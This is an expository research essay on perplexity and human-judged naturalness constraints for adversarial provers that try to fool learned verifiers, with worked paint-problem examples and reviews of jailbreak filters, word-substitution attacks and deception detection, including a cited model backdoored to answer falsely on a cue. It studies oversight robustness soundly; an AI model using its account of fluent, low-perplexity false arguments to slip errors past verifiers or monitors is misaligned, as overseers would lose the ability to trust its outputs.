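# Naturalness and perplexity constraints on adversarial arguments to verifiers

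## Provers, verifiers and the reason to limit the attack

A verifier is a person or model that reads an argument for some answer and accepts or rejects it. The prover is the person or model that presents the argument, and it often knows more than the verifier. Computer scientists have studied this pairing since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy party questions a powerful one that it has no reason to trust. The setting now matters in practice because language models write arguments that their readers could not have produced. A developer who cannot check them all would like a cheaper verifier, often a smaller language model, to do it. But there is usually some text that makes a learned verifier judge wrongly. Researchers who use a naturalness constraint accept this and claim robustness only against arguments that resemble ordinary or honest text.

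A grade-school maths problem shows the two roles. Two flatmates want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars, and they split the bill equally. An honest prover adds the areas to get 1,150, divides by 400 to get 2.875, rounds up to 3 gallons and concludes that each flatmate pays 75 dollars. Suppose a prover writes the same solution but gives the quotient as 3.25, so that the flatmates need 4 gallons and pay 100 dollars each. Every later step follows correctly from the wrong quotient, and the prose is as clear as before. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes this faulty solution among several that earned high scores from verifiers trained for the paper.

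### Completeness and soundness

A useful verifier must accept good arguments and reject bad ones, which are separate properties in the theory. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definitions, with an error rate for each property. Let $S$ be the set of true claims.

- Completeness: if $x \in S$, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ when it faces the intended prover $p$.
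- Soundness: if $x \notin S$, the verifier rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ when it faces any prover $p'$ whatever.

The two error rates must sum to less than 1, which rules out a verifier that ignores the argument and tosses a coin. Most of the difficulty comes from soundness, which must hold against every prover, whereas completeness concerns only one.

Sometimes a verifier can meet the demand. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule contains a conflict. The schedule has $J$ requirements about speakers and rooms, which she can check against fixed records. If she checks one requirement chosen uniformly at random, she exposes a conflicting schedule with probability at least $1/J$. If there are 40 requirements and she checks a random 20, she exposes it at least half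 the time. Nothing the prover writes in defence of the schedule changes these probabilities, because they depend on her random choice and not on how well she resists persuasion.

A learned verifier has nothing comparable. Its accuracy comes from fitting labelled examples, and developers usually measure that accuracy on average. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish this expected loss from the worst-case loss. A code-checking model with a low expected loss usually judges new code correctly, even if a prover could find some wrong code that fools it. If the model has a low worst-case loss, no code is likely to fool it. Zhang and colleagues point out that model judges agree well with human preferences overall but still favour answers for their position, length or authorship. A prover could exploit any of these biases.

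A verifier is also not much use on questions near the limit of its own ability. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a fixed language model cross-examined another model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its verdicts fell to near chance, and the answers it accepted were no longer clearly more accurate than those it rejected.

More training seems unlikely to close the gap, because any training set can include only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model handles), there are about $10^{940}$ possible arguments of 200 tokens. Progress in neighbouring fields has also been discouraging. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that after a decade of work, even the "toy" problem of defending against tiny pixel changes to images remains largely unsolved.

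In theory, training can produce a fully sound verifier. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training two parties in a game where the prover argues for a particular answer, right or wrong, and the verifier tries to work out the truth. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in their version, where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then gives its best response, an equilibrium exists exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) contains a similar theorem for a game in which one model solves the problem and others write up the proof. But the proof by Kirchner and colleagues allows the prover to be any function from problems to texts. Real language models can represent only some of these functions, and nobody can guarantee that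 training neural networks will reach the equilibrium.

### How Kirchner and colleagues narrow the adversary

Their definition therefore requires soundness only against provers from the same model family as the honest one, meaning models of a certain size and architecture produced by certain training algorithms. They reason that a developer only needs a verifier that is robust to the models from which it solicits answers. In the experiments they relax the requirement further, so that the verifier need only withstand a limited set of attacks that are relatively "close" to the honest prover. The intuition is that the verifier should not miss a small error that invalidates the conclusion, such as the one in the paint problem.

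The family limit restricts which models may write the argument, but not what the argument may look like. A language model assigns some probability to every string, so a member of the same family could in principle produce gibberish that happens to fool the verifier. The closeness limit keeps the text ordinary, but the definition doesn't specify a distance. In practice, closeness comes from the training set-up. The deceptive prover starts from the same weights as the honest one, trains for a limited number of steps and incurs a small penalty for drifting from its starting point. The paper concedes that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every deceptive prover in the family.

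A more explicit constraint would define the threat set, meaning the texts or provers against which someone claims robustness. This requires some measure of how ordinary a text is.

### Perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity. Take a reference model, which is any language model that assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text $z$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\right).$$

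Suppose the text is "Each pays half the cost", with one token per word, and the reference model gives the five tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The product is 1/512. The average negative log-probability is $\log(512)/5 \approx 1.25$, and its exponential, the perplexity, is about 3.5. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. If the last word were "giraffe", with a probability of 1/65,536, the perplexity would be about 28.

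The same word "giraffe" would barely change the perplexity of a long text. If the other 199 tokens of a 200-token argument are as predictable as those in the original sentence, "giraffe" raises the perplexity from 3.5 to about 3.7. This is why Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also score a text in short windows and flag it if any window looks improbable.

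Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A reference model that cannot do the division may find "3.25" about as likely as "2.875".

### Four forms of the constraint

A likelihood threshold on each text limits the threat set to texts $z$ with $\mathrm{PPL}(z) \le \tau$, for some cut-off $\tau$. The reference model and cut-off determine what counts as natural. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) use a reference model that looks only at pairs of adjacent tokens, with counts from a trillion tokens of text. They set the cut-off at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of natural text, and apply it to windows of eight tokens.

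If people judge each text, the threat set contains whatever a reader would take for a normal argument. This is closer to what people mean by "natural", but it depends on the reader, how much time they have and whether anyone has warned them to look for problems.

*A limit on the prover's whole distribution.* Let $P$ be the distribution of texts that the honest prover writes and $Q$ that of the adversary. One can then require, for instance, that the KL divergence

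$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right]$$

stay below some bound. The ratio inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which tells how many times more probable a text is under the adversary than under the honest prover. The small penalty in Kirchner and colleagues is of this type, with two differences. It discourages large departures without forbidding them, and it measures them from the model's starting point and not from the finished honest prover.

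*Indistinguishability by a class of tests.* Each test in a chosen class reads a text and outputs 0 or 1, and the constraint is that no test in the class may output 1 much more often on the adversary's texts than on honest ones. If the class contains every possible test, the largest gap between these two rates is the total variation distance between $Q$ and $P$. Smaller classes give weaker constraints. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small discriminator to tell their two provers apart. It did so almost perfectly at the end of the first round of training and was close to guessing throughout the last round.

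One can also define the class by running time, as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) does in a theorem about prompts. For any language model and any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there exist an altered model and an adversarial source whose prompts make the altered model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

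Rules for single texts and rules for distributions can give different results. A prover might open all its false arguments, and only those, with the words "Let us begin by listing what we know". Each argument on its own would pass a perplexity threshold and seem normal to a reader. But a test that looks for the phrase would separate this prover from an honest one, and the density ratio of its texts would be large. Conversely, an honest prover will sometimes write something clumsy enough to fail the threshold.

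### A filter or an assumption

A developer who has chosen a perplexity cut-off $\tau$ can enforce it with a program that rejects any argument above the cut-off before the verifier reads it. The filter is then part of the verifier, and the combined system accepts an argument $z$ only if the original verifier accepts it and $\mathrm{PPL}(z) \le \tau$. The combined system's soundness is again a claim about every text, since an attacker may submit anything.

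The filter also rejects some honest texts, and these false alarms reduce completeness. If a verifier accepts 95% of honest correct arguments and the filter rejects 10% of them, the combination may accept as few as 85%. A 10% rate is plausible, since Jain and colleagues found that their filters flagged nearly one in ten ordinary prompts, which they thought untenable for a filter that discards what it flags.

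The other option is to assume that attackers stay below the cut-off. This assumption doesn't block any attacks, but it narrows the claim from "no argument fools this verifier" to "no natural argument fools it", so fooling the unfiltered verifier with unnatural text doesn't refute the claim. The same cut-off can serve as both a filter and an assumption. Boreiko and colleagues describe theirs as a filter that takes little compute, and they also use it to decide which attacks count when they compare attack methods.

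Assuming a limited attacker is still useful. Studies of image classifiers long restricted the attacker to small changes to a given picture. Rando and colleagues describe resisting such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they credit the restriction with making methods comparable. They note that work on language models almost always leaves the attack unbounded, which has made comparison harder. Similarly, a verifier that accepts natural false arguments is unsafe, but a verifier that rejects all of them may still fail on stranger text.

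### Which rules match a real attacker

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what would make an attacker comply with it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked this question about the image literature in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sorted the rules for attackers into five classes and looked for a real situation that fit each one.

| Rule | What the attacker may do | Situation that fits |
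|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so slightly that no human could notice | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks real to a human | Walking past face recognition in disguise while guards watch |
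| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain payload | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They had found no real case for the rule in the top row, yet most of the papers in their survey came closest to adopting that rule. Attackers prefer easy methods. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of computing a subtle sticker for it.

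Naturalness constraints on arguments belong with non-suspicious input, though a false argument also carries a payload because it has to support the wrong answer. In the disguise example, Gilmer and colleagues add that without guards the attacker has no constraint at all. By the same reasoning, a naturalness assumption is plausible when a person who would object to gibberish reads the argument, or when a filter is in use. It is much less plausible when a model reads the argument without either check. Jain and colleagues argue similarly that no human checks the prompts given to a language model, so an attacker gains little by hiding, and they propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

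In Kirchner and colleagues' work, the adversary is a model in the developer's own training run, so no outsider chooses the words. The constraint amounts to a prediction about what a short run from a sensible starting point will produce. This prediction seems fair, but it would not cover a prover that someone else had fine-tuned to attack the verifier.

Even the tightest constraint on the attacker leaves some errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. The equivalent for a verifier is a prover that writes exactly as the honest one does, mistakes included. If the honest prover is wrong on 10% of problems and the verifier accepts 20% of those wrong solutions, then it accepts a wrong solution on 2% of all problems, even without an adversary. An attacker who samples repeatedly from the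 honest prover and submits only wrong solutions raises that rate to 20%.

Robustness to the attacks in a threat set may also be a poor guide to robustness just outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits, one that nobody had broken under the small-change rule. When the attacker could alter the background of an image while leaving the digit readable, the defended classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

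## Scoring an argument with a reference model

To turn the perplexity formula into a rule, a developer has to pick a reference model, decide what text to put before the argument, combine the token scores into one number and set a cut-off. Each decision changes which false arguments count as natural. Some of these decisions also make the score depend partly on a judgement about truth, even though it looks like a measure of style.

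### From token probabilities to a score

The reference model can be as simple as the table of adjacent-token counts that Boreiko and colleagues used, or as capable as the verifier. A simple model assigns low probability to gibberish and little else. A capable model has learned facts and some arithmetic, so it also assigns low probability to some errors. In the paint problem, a model that can divide 1,150 by 400 gives "2.875" a much higher probability than "3.25". This makes the constraint stricter, but only because the reference model is detecting some of the errors that the verifier is meant to catch.

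The developer can score the argument $z$ alone, using $p(z)$, or given the problem $x$, using $p(z \mid x)$. Suppose a prover misquotes the paint problem and gives the third room 350 square feet instead of 250. The misquotation is unremarkable under $p(z)$ but looks improbable under $p(z \mid x)$, because the problem states 250. Scoring given the problem also penalises a fluent solution to some other problem. The developer could also include the claimed answer in the reference model's input, but this may help a dishonest prover, because a quotient that rounds up to 4 gallons becomes more likely when the solution has to end at 100 dollars each.

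The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the reference model assigns to it. Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.22 has a surprisal of about 1.5 nats, and a token with probability 1 in 22,000 has a surprisal of about 10. The developer can average surprisal over the whole text or take the highest average from any short window, which gives the windowed perplexity.

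An invented example shows how much this choice matters. An honest argument has 200 tokens at 1.5 nats each. A second argument is the same except for one false step, which has a surprisal 6 nats higher than the true step, so the reference model assigns it about 1/400 of the probability. In a third argument, 20 consecutive tokens are gibberish at 10 nats each.

| Invented argument of 200 tokens | Perplexity of the whole text | Perplexity of the worst 20-token window |
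|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One false step | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Twenty tokens of gibberish | 10.5 | about 22,000 |

The gibberish stands out on both measures, most clearly in the window. The false step, like "giraffe" earlier, hardly changes the average over a long text. In a 20-token window, the step's 6 nats are averaged over far fewer tokens and raise the perplexity from 4.5 to 6.0, which seems enough to set a cut-off between those values.

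A cut-off on the highest window perplexity can't reliably separate the false step from honest text, because surprisal varies from token to token in real honest text. Suppose it varies independently around a mean of 1.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The average over a 20-token window then has a standard deviation of about 0.45 nats. If an honest argument contains ten such windows, the highest perplexity among them will typically be about 9. A cut-off low enough to catch the false step at 6.0 would therefore reject most honest arguments. The gibberish window lies 19 standard deviations above the honest average, so the developer can catch it with almost no false alarms.

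Shrinking the window doesn't obviously help. In an 8-token window the false step would give a perplexity of 9.5 instead of 6.0, but harmless unlikely tokens would also have more effect on the score. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that many of the tokens models most often wrote with low probability when reasoning were words such as "Okay" and "Just", where several continuations would have worked equally well.

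Windows are still useful because, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Think with Confidence*, an average over a whole solution can hide a breakdown at one step. They score solutions by their worst window, or by the average of the worst tenth of their windows. Their windows are much longer, at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and they measure token confidence instead of perplexity. Token confidence is high when the model concentrates its prediction on one next token, even if the text then contains a different one. This measure suits a model monitoring its own uncertainty better than it suits an adversarial prover's text, because a false token in a place where the model was sure of the true one would raise perplexity but leave the confidence there high.

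### Setting the cut-off from honest examples

Developers usually choose a cut-off by scoring a sample of honest arguments and taking a percentile of the scores. If 990 of 1,000 honest arguments score below some value, a cut-off at that value should reject about 1% of similar arguments in future. Developers don't need examples of false arguments to do this, which is useful because they don't know what an attacker will write.

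A small sample makes the cut-off unstable. Fu and colleagues generate 16 sample solutions for each new problem. In one version of their method, they set the cut-off at the tenth percentile of confidence, so two or three solutions largely determine it.

If the score is the worst window in an argument, the percentile also holds only for arguments of similar length. Suppose an honest 20-token window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others. An argument with 10 windows then triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one with 100 windows nearly 10% of the time. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) measured the same effect in the confidence scores of Fu and colleagues. Mallappa took long solutions to competition maths problems from a small reasoning model and scored the first 2,048 tokens of each, then the first 6,144. The lowest window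 average was 0.74 lower on the longer stretch, but only 0.15 lower after Mallappa shuffled the tokens within each solution. Confidence evidently drifts so slowly over a text that even a 2,048-token window doesn't average the drift away. A developer who uses windows should therefore set separate cut-offs for short and long arguments, or correct the score for length.

It is harder to decide whose honest text to sample. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) compared human dialogue with text from beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Under a small GPT-2 model, the machine text clustered at low perplexity, while the human text had a long tail of high values. A cut-off that suits the machine text would reject much of the human text.

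Mathematical mistakes show a similar difference. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and 224 solutions from language models. They split the wrong passages into steps and measured the highest probability a small model gave to any token of the next step. The average was 0.33 for the models' mistakes and 0.11 for the students'. This score isn't a perplexity, but they report that step-level perplexity shows the same pattern. Rewriting the students' steps in a standard format made them less predictable, lowering the average to 0.06. So a cut-off calibrated on model-written solutions could exclude human reasoning for reasons that have little to do with presentation.

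A developer might still reasonably exclude student answers, to confine the verifier to the text on which it works best. All four judge models that Mao and colleagues tested graded the machine solutions more accurately than the student answers. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 13% of the machine solutions and 29% of the student answers. But excluding student answers reduces completeness if students are among the intended provers.

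### Text that is too predictable

Text with very low perplexity can also be unnatural, so an upper limit on perplexity is not enough to ensure naturalness. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents and compared the results with human text. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under the model. When the model always took its most probable next token, the perplexity fell to 1.50, and 74% of the continuations ended in a repeating phrase. Beam search gave a similar perplexity of 1.48.

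Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, a language model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. This held for nearly all the phrases they tried. People rarely write like this. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that speakers avoid stating the obvious, so natural text often uses less probable words that carry more information.

The same point applies to a biased coin. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) uses one that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody expects to see all heads, because there are more than $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails. Information theorists call a sequence typical if its average negative log-probability per symbol is close to the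 source's entropy, which is the expected value of that average. For long sequences, nearly all of the probability belongs to typical ones. The all-heads sequence is unnatural because its perplexity is too low, at 1.67 compared with about 1.96 for a typical sequence.

This suggests adding a lower cut-off on perplexity, so that text must be neither too surprising nor too predictable. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) proposes a finer version, in which the surprisal of each word in natural text (its negative log probability under the model) should be close to the entropy of the model's predictions at that position. A name that could have been any of a thousand names passes, because the entropy there is also high. A wrong quotient after a division that the model can do would stand out, because the entropy there is almost zero. This word-by-word test would miss repetition, though, because surprisal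 and entropy are both low inside a loop. A lower cut-off on the perplexity of the text would still catch the loop.

The model's own entropy is also an unreliable guide to the perplexity of honest text. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without restriction, the samples had a perplexity of 22.73, well above the 12.38 of human text. Human text was too predictable to be typical of that model's output, although readers found the model's own samples incoherent. Later models fit human text much better, but it is still better to calibrate both cut-offs on honest examples than to derive them from the entropy.

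### How many arguments pass

The typical set also gives a rough count of the texts that a naturalness constraint allows. Suppose again that arguments have 200 tokens and that the reference model's entropy is 1.5 nats per token. A typical argument then has a negative log-probability of about 300 nats, so its probability is about $e^{-300}$. Typical arguments share nearly all of the probability, so there are about $e^{300}$ of them, or $10^{130}$.

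The constraint therefore leaves $10^{130}$ of the $10^{940}$ possible texts, still far too many to test. The calculation is crude because it ignores variation between problems and treats 1.5 nats as a constant, but no plausible correction would make the remaining number small.

Typicality is not needed to bound the number of 200-token texts that pass a perplexity cut-off $\tau$. Each text that passes has a probability of at least $\tau^{-200}$, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most $\tau^{200}$ texts can pass. For a cut-off of 6, the bound is about $10^{156}$.

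The count doesn't separate false survivors from correct ones, but the paint problem suggests that a great many are false. Suppose every typical correct solution is changed by replacing 2.875 with 3.25 and adjusting the later steps. Different correct solutions become different faulty ones, so there are about as many faulty solutions of this one kind as typical correct ones. If the change lowers log-probability by 6 nats, each faulty solution is about 400 times less probable than its original, and almost all of them still pass a whole-text cut-off of 5. A prover that samples from the reference model would rarely write one, but this low probability doesn't protect against an adversarial prover, which chooses its text.

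### Does falsehood lower the likelihood?

The example assumed that the false step lowers the argument's log-probability by 6 nats. If falsehoods reliably lowered it by much more, a perplexity cut-off would exclude them along with the gibberish, and the verifier would have little left to do. Some researchers have tried to use likelihood this way.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, used perplexity to debunk claims about COVID-19 when labelled examples were scarce. For each claim, they retrieved three relevant sentences from scientific papers or from sources that fact-checkers had cited. They tuned a small GPT-2 model on these sentences, without showing it the claims or their labels, then measured each claim's perplexity. In the paper's examples, the false claims that 5G helps the virus spread and that home remedies can cure or prevent the disease scored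 178 and 146, while four true claims scored between 5.8 and 8.4.

Overall, Lee and colleagues' method correctly classified 75.4% of 142 scientific claims and 74.4% of 340 political claims, using a cut-off they chose by cross-validation. Most of the claims were false, so always answering "false" would have scored about 71% and 77%, respectively. The best cut-off also varied between 15 and 24 across parts of the scientific set. The method did beat several supervised systems on the scientific claims, but the gap between true and false claims was generally much smaller than in the examples.

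Short claims are also a favourable case. After the words "5G communication transmits", Lee and colleagues report a probability of 0.7 for "information" and 0.0002 for "COVID-19", so the false word adds about 8 nats of surprisal. This more than doubles the perplexity of a ten-token claim but raises that of a 200-token argument by about 4%.

Language models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to a falsehood than to the truth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a language model to write something false. The model may have learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 for $1241 \times 123$, or it may have learned the text well, including a popular misconception the text contains. The paper calls answers of the second kind imitative falsehoods, defined as false answers with high likelihood on the training distribution. An example is that breaking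 a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions to elicit such answers. In one test, they compared the likelihood that each model gave to true and false reference answers, given the question. No model clearly beat random guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. These models dated from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones have improved. Lin and colleagues also deliberately made the set hard by dropping many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the results don't show how common high-likelihood falsehoods are. They do show that a better fit to human text can raise the likelihood of a falsehood, so a stronger reference model is not automatically a better detector.

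Templates, as well as misconceptions, can supply false statements with low perplexity. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. They took a true sentence from a template, substituted every other possible value of the property, and computed the perplexity of each version. They kept a false version only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence. They also discarded any fact whose true version did not rank in the most likely tenth, reasoning that the model had probably not learned it.

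For Llama 2-7b, this procedure still produced 1,570 statements, half of them false, and the false ones often had lower perplexity than the true ones. Because the procedure selected for this property, its output can't be used to estimate how common such statements are. But an attacker can select the same way, and even fixed templates and simple facts yielded plenty of these statements.

Servedio and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's hidden states, the activations it computes as it reads. At one layer, a classifier told true from false with an average accuracy of 77%, even though the perplexities were matched. Accuracy fell to about 59% on the model's own answers to trivia questions. The hidden states evidently contained some information about truth that was not reflected in the output probabilities, but not enough to rely on.

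### Likelihood and wrong reasoning steps

Recent measurements give little support to the idea that a reference model assigns lower probability to a bad inference than to a factual error, such as a wrong capital city. Most use the AUROC, which here is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

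Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, tested perplexity on individual steps that two small models wrote while answering medical and biology questions. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.61, while a classifier that tracked how the hidden states changed from layer to layer reached 0.73 to 0.79. *STEP* (2026) reports that perplexity had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.58 on whole solutions to four sets of general-knowledge, reading and science questions.

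*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) found that perplexity and three similar scores caught no wrong solutions for any of three models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The best cut-off labelled every solution correct. The paper attributes this to the True/False format, in which token probabilities look much the same for right and wrong reasoning.

*Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It removed steps from the worked examples in a prompt and measured the perplexity and accuracy of the reasoning a model then wrote. Accuracy tended to be lower when perplexity was higher. But this correlation is across versions of a prompt, whereas a verifier has to judge a single argument.

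Fu and colleagues improved accuracy by comparing the confidence of solutions to the same problem. They sampled 512 solutions from DeepSeek-8B for each problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A vote among all the solutions gave the right answer to 82.3% of the problems. When they kept only the tenth of solutions whose least confident windows had the highest confidence, and weighted the votes by confidence, this rose to 87.5%. But on another competition, the same filter lowered the accuracy of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 92.9% to 90.5%.

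Some of the signal in such scores may come from the length of the solution. In Mallappa's data, ranking solutions from shortest to longest predicted correctness at least as well as the worst-window score did. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the worst-window score had an AUROC of 0.49 on competition problems and 0.52 on grade-school ones. The study used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Fu and colleagues report gains for larger models on harder problems, so its results don't refute theirs, but they are a reason to check for length first. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) concludes more mildly that windowed scores recover part of the information about correctness and depend heavily on the window length.

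Part of the signal also comes from expressions of doubt. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, the least probable 5–15% of tokens best separated right from wrong solutions, and the low-probability tokens included "confuse" and "misunderstood" as well as the interchangeable words. A model that gets confused while solving a problem often says so, which affects the score. A prover trying to get a wrong answer accepted has no reason to admit confusion, and it can also keep its argument short.

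Nearly all of these experiments concern mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly. The wrong steps a model samples usually have fairly high probability under that model, which may explain why perplexity detects them so poorly. Deliberate falsehoods could be easier to detect. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that a monitoring model had flagged as deceptive. For two of the three main models, low token probability was a weaker sign of deception than the model's stated estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Those estimates reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88.

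Asad and colleagues found that both signals failed, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, on a model that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared. The training had apparently made false answers as natural for that model as true ones, so a developer could not use the model's own probabilities to expose it.

### What evidence adds

Lee and colleagues got their result, such as it was, by supplying evidence. A short piece of algebra shows what this does. If $e$ is the evidence, the cost of a text $z$ splits into two parts:

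$$-\log p(z \mid e) = -\log p(z) - \log\frac{p(z \mid e)}{p(z)}.$$

The first part is the text's surprisal without the evidence, which is the ordinary measure of naturalness. The second part lowers the total if the evidence makes the text more likely and raises it if the evidence makes the text less likely. A fluent falsehood has low surprisal without the evidence, so it has to be caught by the second part, which uses a language model to check the content.

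Scoring an argument with a reference model is a loose check. Lee and colleagues expected true claims to share terms and synonyms with their evidence, as they do in the example they print. In the claim, the virus spreads mainly "through respiratory droplets", and in the first piece of evidence, transmission is mainly "via respiratory droplets". A claim that borrowed this wording and inserted "not" would keep most of the overlap. Whether it would score badly depends on how much that one word lowers the probability the model assigns.

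Supplying evidence to the reference model also changes what a robustness claim means. "No natural argument fools this verifier" is a claim about the verifier if the reference model is given only ordinary text. But a reference model given a correct solution will rate many false arguments as unnatural, which removes them from the threat set and makes the verifier look robust partly because another model has already screened the arguments for errors. A developer who enforces the constraint as a filter can fairly count that screening as part of the system, but then has to consider how easily an attacker could fool the reference model too.

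The evidence also has to exist. Fact-checkers can often find a relevant paper or news report. But in the paint problem, the evidence that would show that 3.25 is wrong is the correct quotient, and a developer who already has it can check the answer without reading an argument.

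## Asking people whether an argument looks natural

A reference model's score stands in for a reader's sense of what is ordinary, so a developer might prefer to ask readers directly. The methods for doing this come mostly from research on attacks that swap a few words in a text to make a classifier mislabel it. In those studies, raters' answers depended heavily on how researchers asked the question and which texts they saw for comparison.

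### Four constraints on altered text

Early papers on these attacks defined success in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed a common definition, under which an altered text is a successful attack if it fools the model and meets whichever of four constraints apply to the situation. The paper illustrates the constraints with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

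| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "Summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Digits and symbols replace many letters |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect that anyone modified the text | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

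Whether a text looks suspicious depends on context. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework could look odd in an academic paper. Sometimes the non-suspicion constraint doesn't apply at all. For example, people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

These constraints assume that the attacker starts from an existing text, whereas a prover can write a false argument from scratch. Even with an original, the constraints do little to stop a small error. In the paint problem, changing 2.875 to 3.25 and adjusting the later steps alters only a few characters, keeps the solution grammatical and gives a reader no reason to suspect tampering. The edit changes the meaning, but any false argument must do that to reach a different answer.

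### The question and the pass mark

Morris and colleagues show raters the original and altered texts side by side and ask whether the changes preserve the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An altered text passes if its average rating is at least 4. They advise against asking how similar the two texts are, because people tend to call sentences that share most of their words similar, even if the meanings differ.

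In one test of non-suspicion, judges see original and altered texts shuffled together and label each one as real or computer-altered. A text passes if the share of judges who call it altered stays below a cap, but the test has no recommended value for the cap.

They applied these tests to two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier misclassifies a review's sentiment. Both programs were meant to produce natural text with the same meaning. Ratings for meaning averaged 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, well short of 4. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The real-or-altered test covered only TextFooler's changes to short film reviews. Judges labelled 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals as altered, so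 they were right 69.2% of the time.

At these rates, the choice of cap matters a lot. Suppose ten judges read each text, and each independently flags an original 19% of the time and an altered text 57% of the time. If a text passes when at most two judges flag it, only about 2% of altered texts pass, but nearly 30% of originals fail. If the cap is five judges, fewer than 1% of originals fail, but 44% of altered texts pass. Real texts vary more than this, since some changes are obvious and others go unnoticed, but a developer would still have to choose between rejecting more originals and passing more altered texts, as with a perplexity cut-off.

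Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules for choosing substitutes until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They also made it reject any change that added a grammatical error. Judges could then tell real from altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. But the attack's success rate on those reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and by more than 70 percentage points on each of two other sets of reviews. The similarity rule for individual words mattered most. Without it the success rate rose to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by only one percentage point. Most of the original attack's success evidently came from substitutions that readers would not accept as synonyms.

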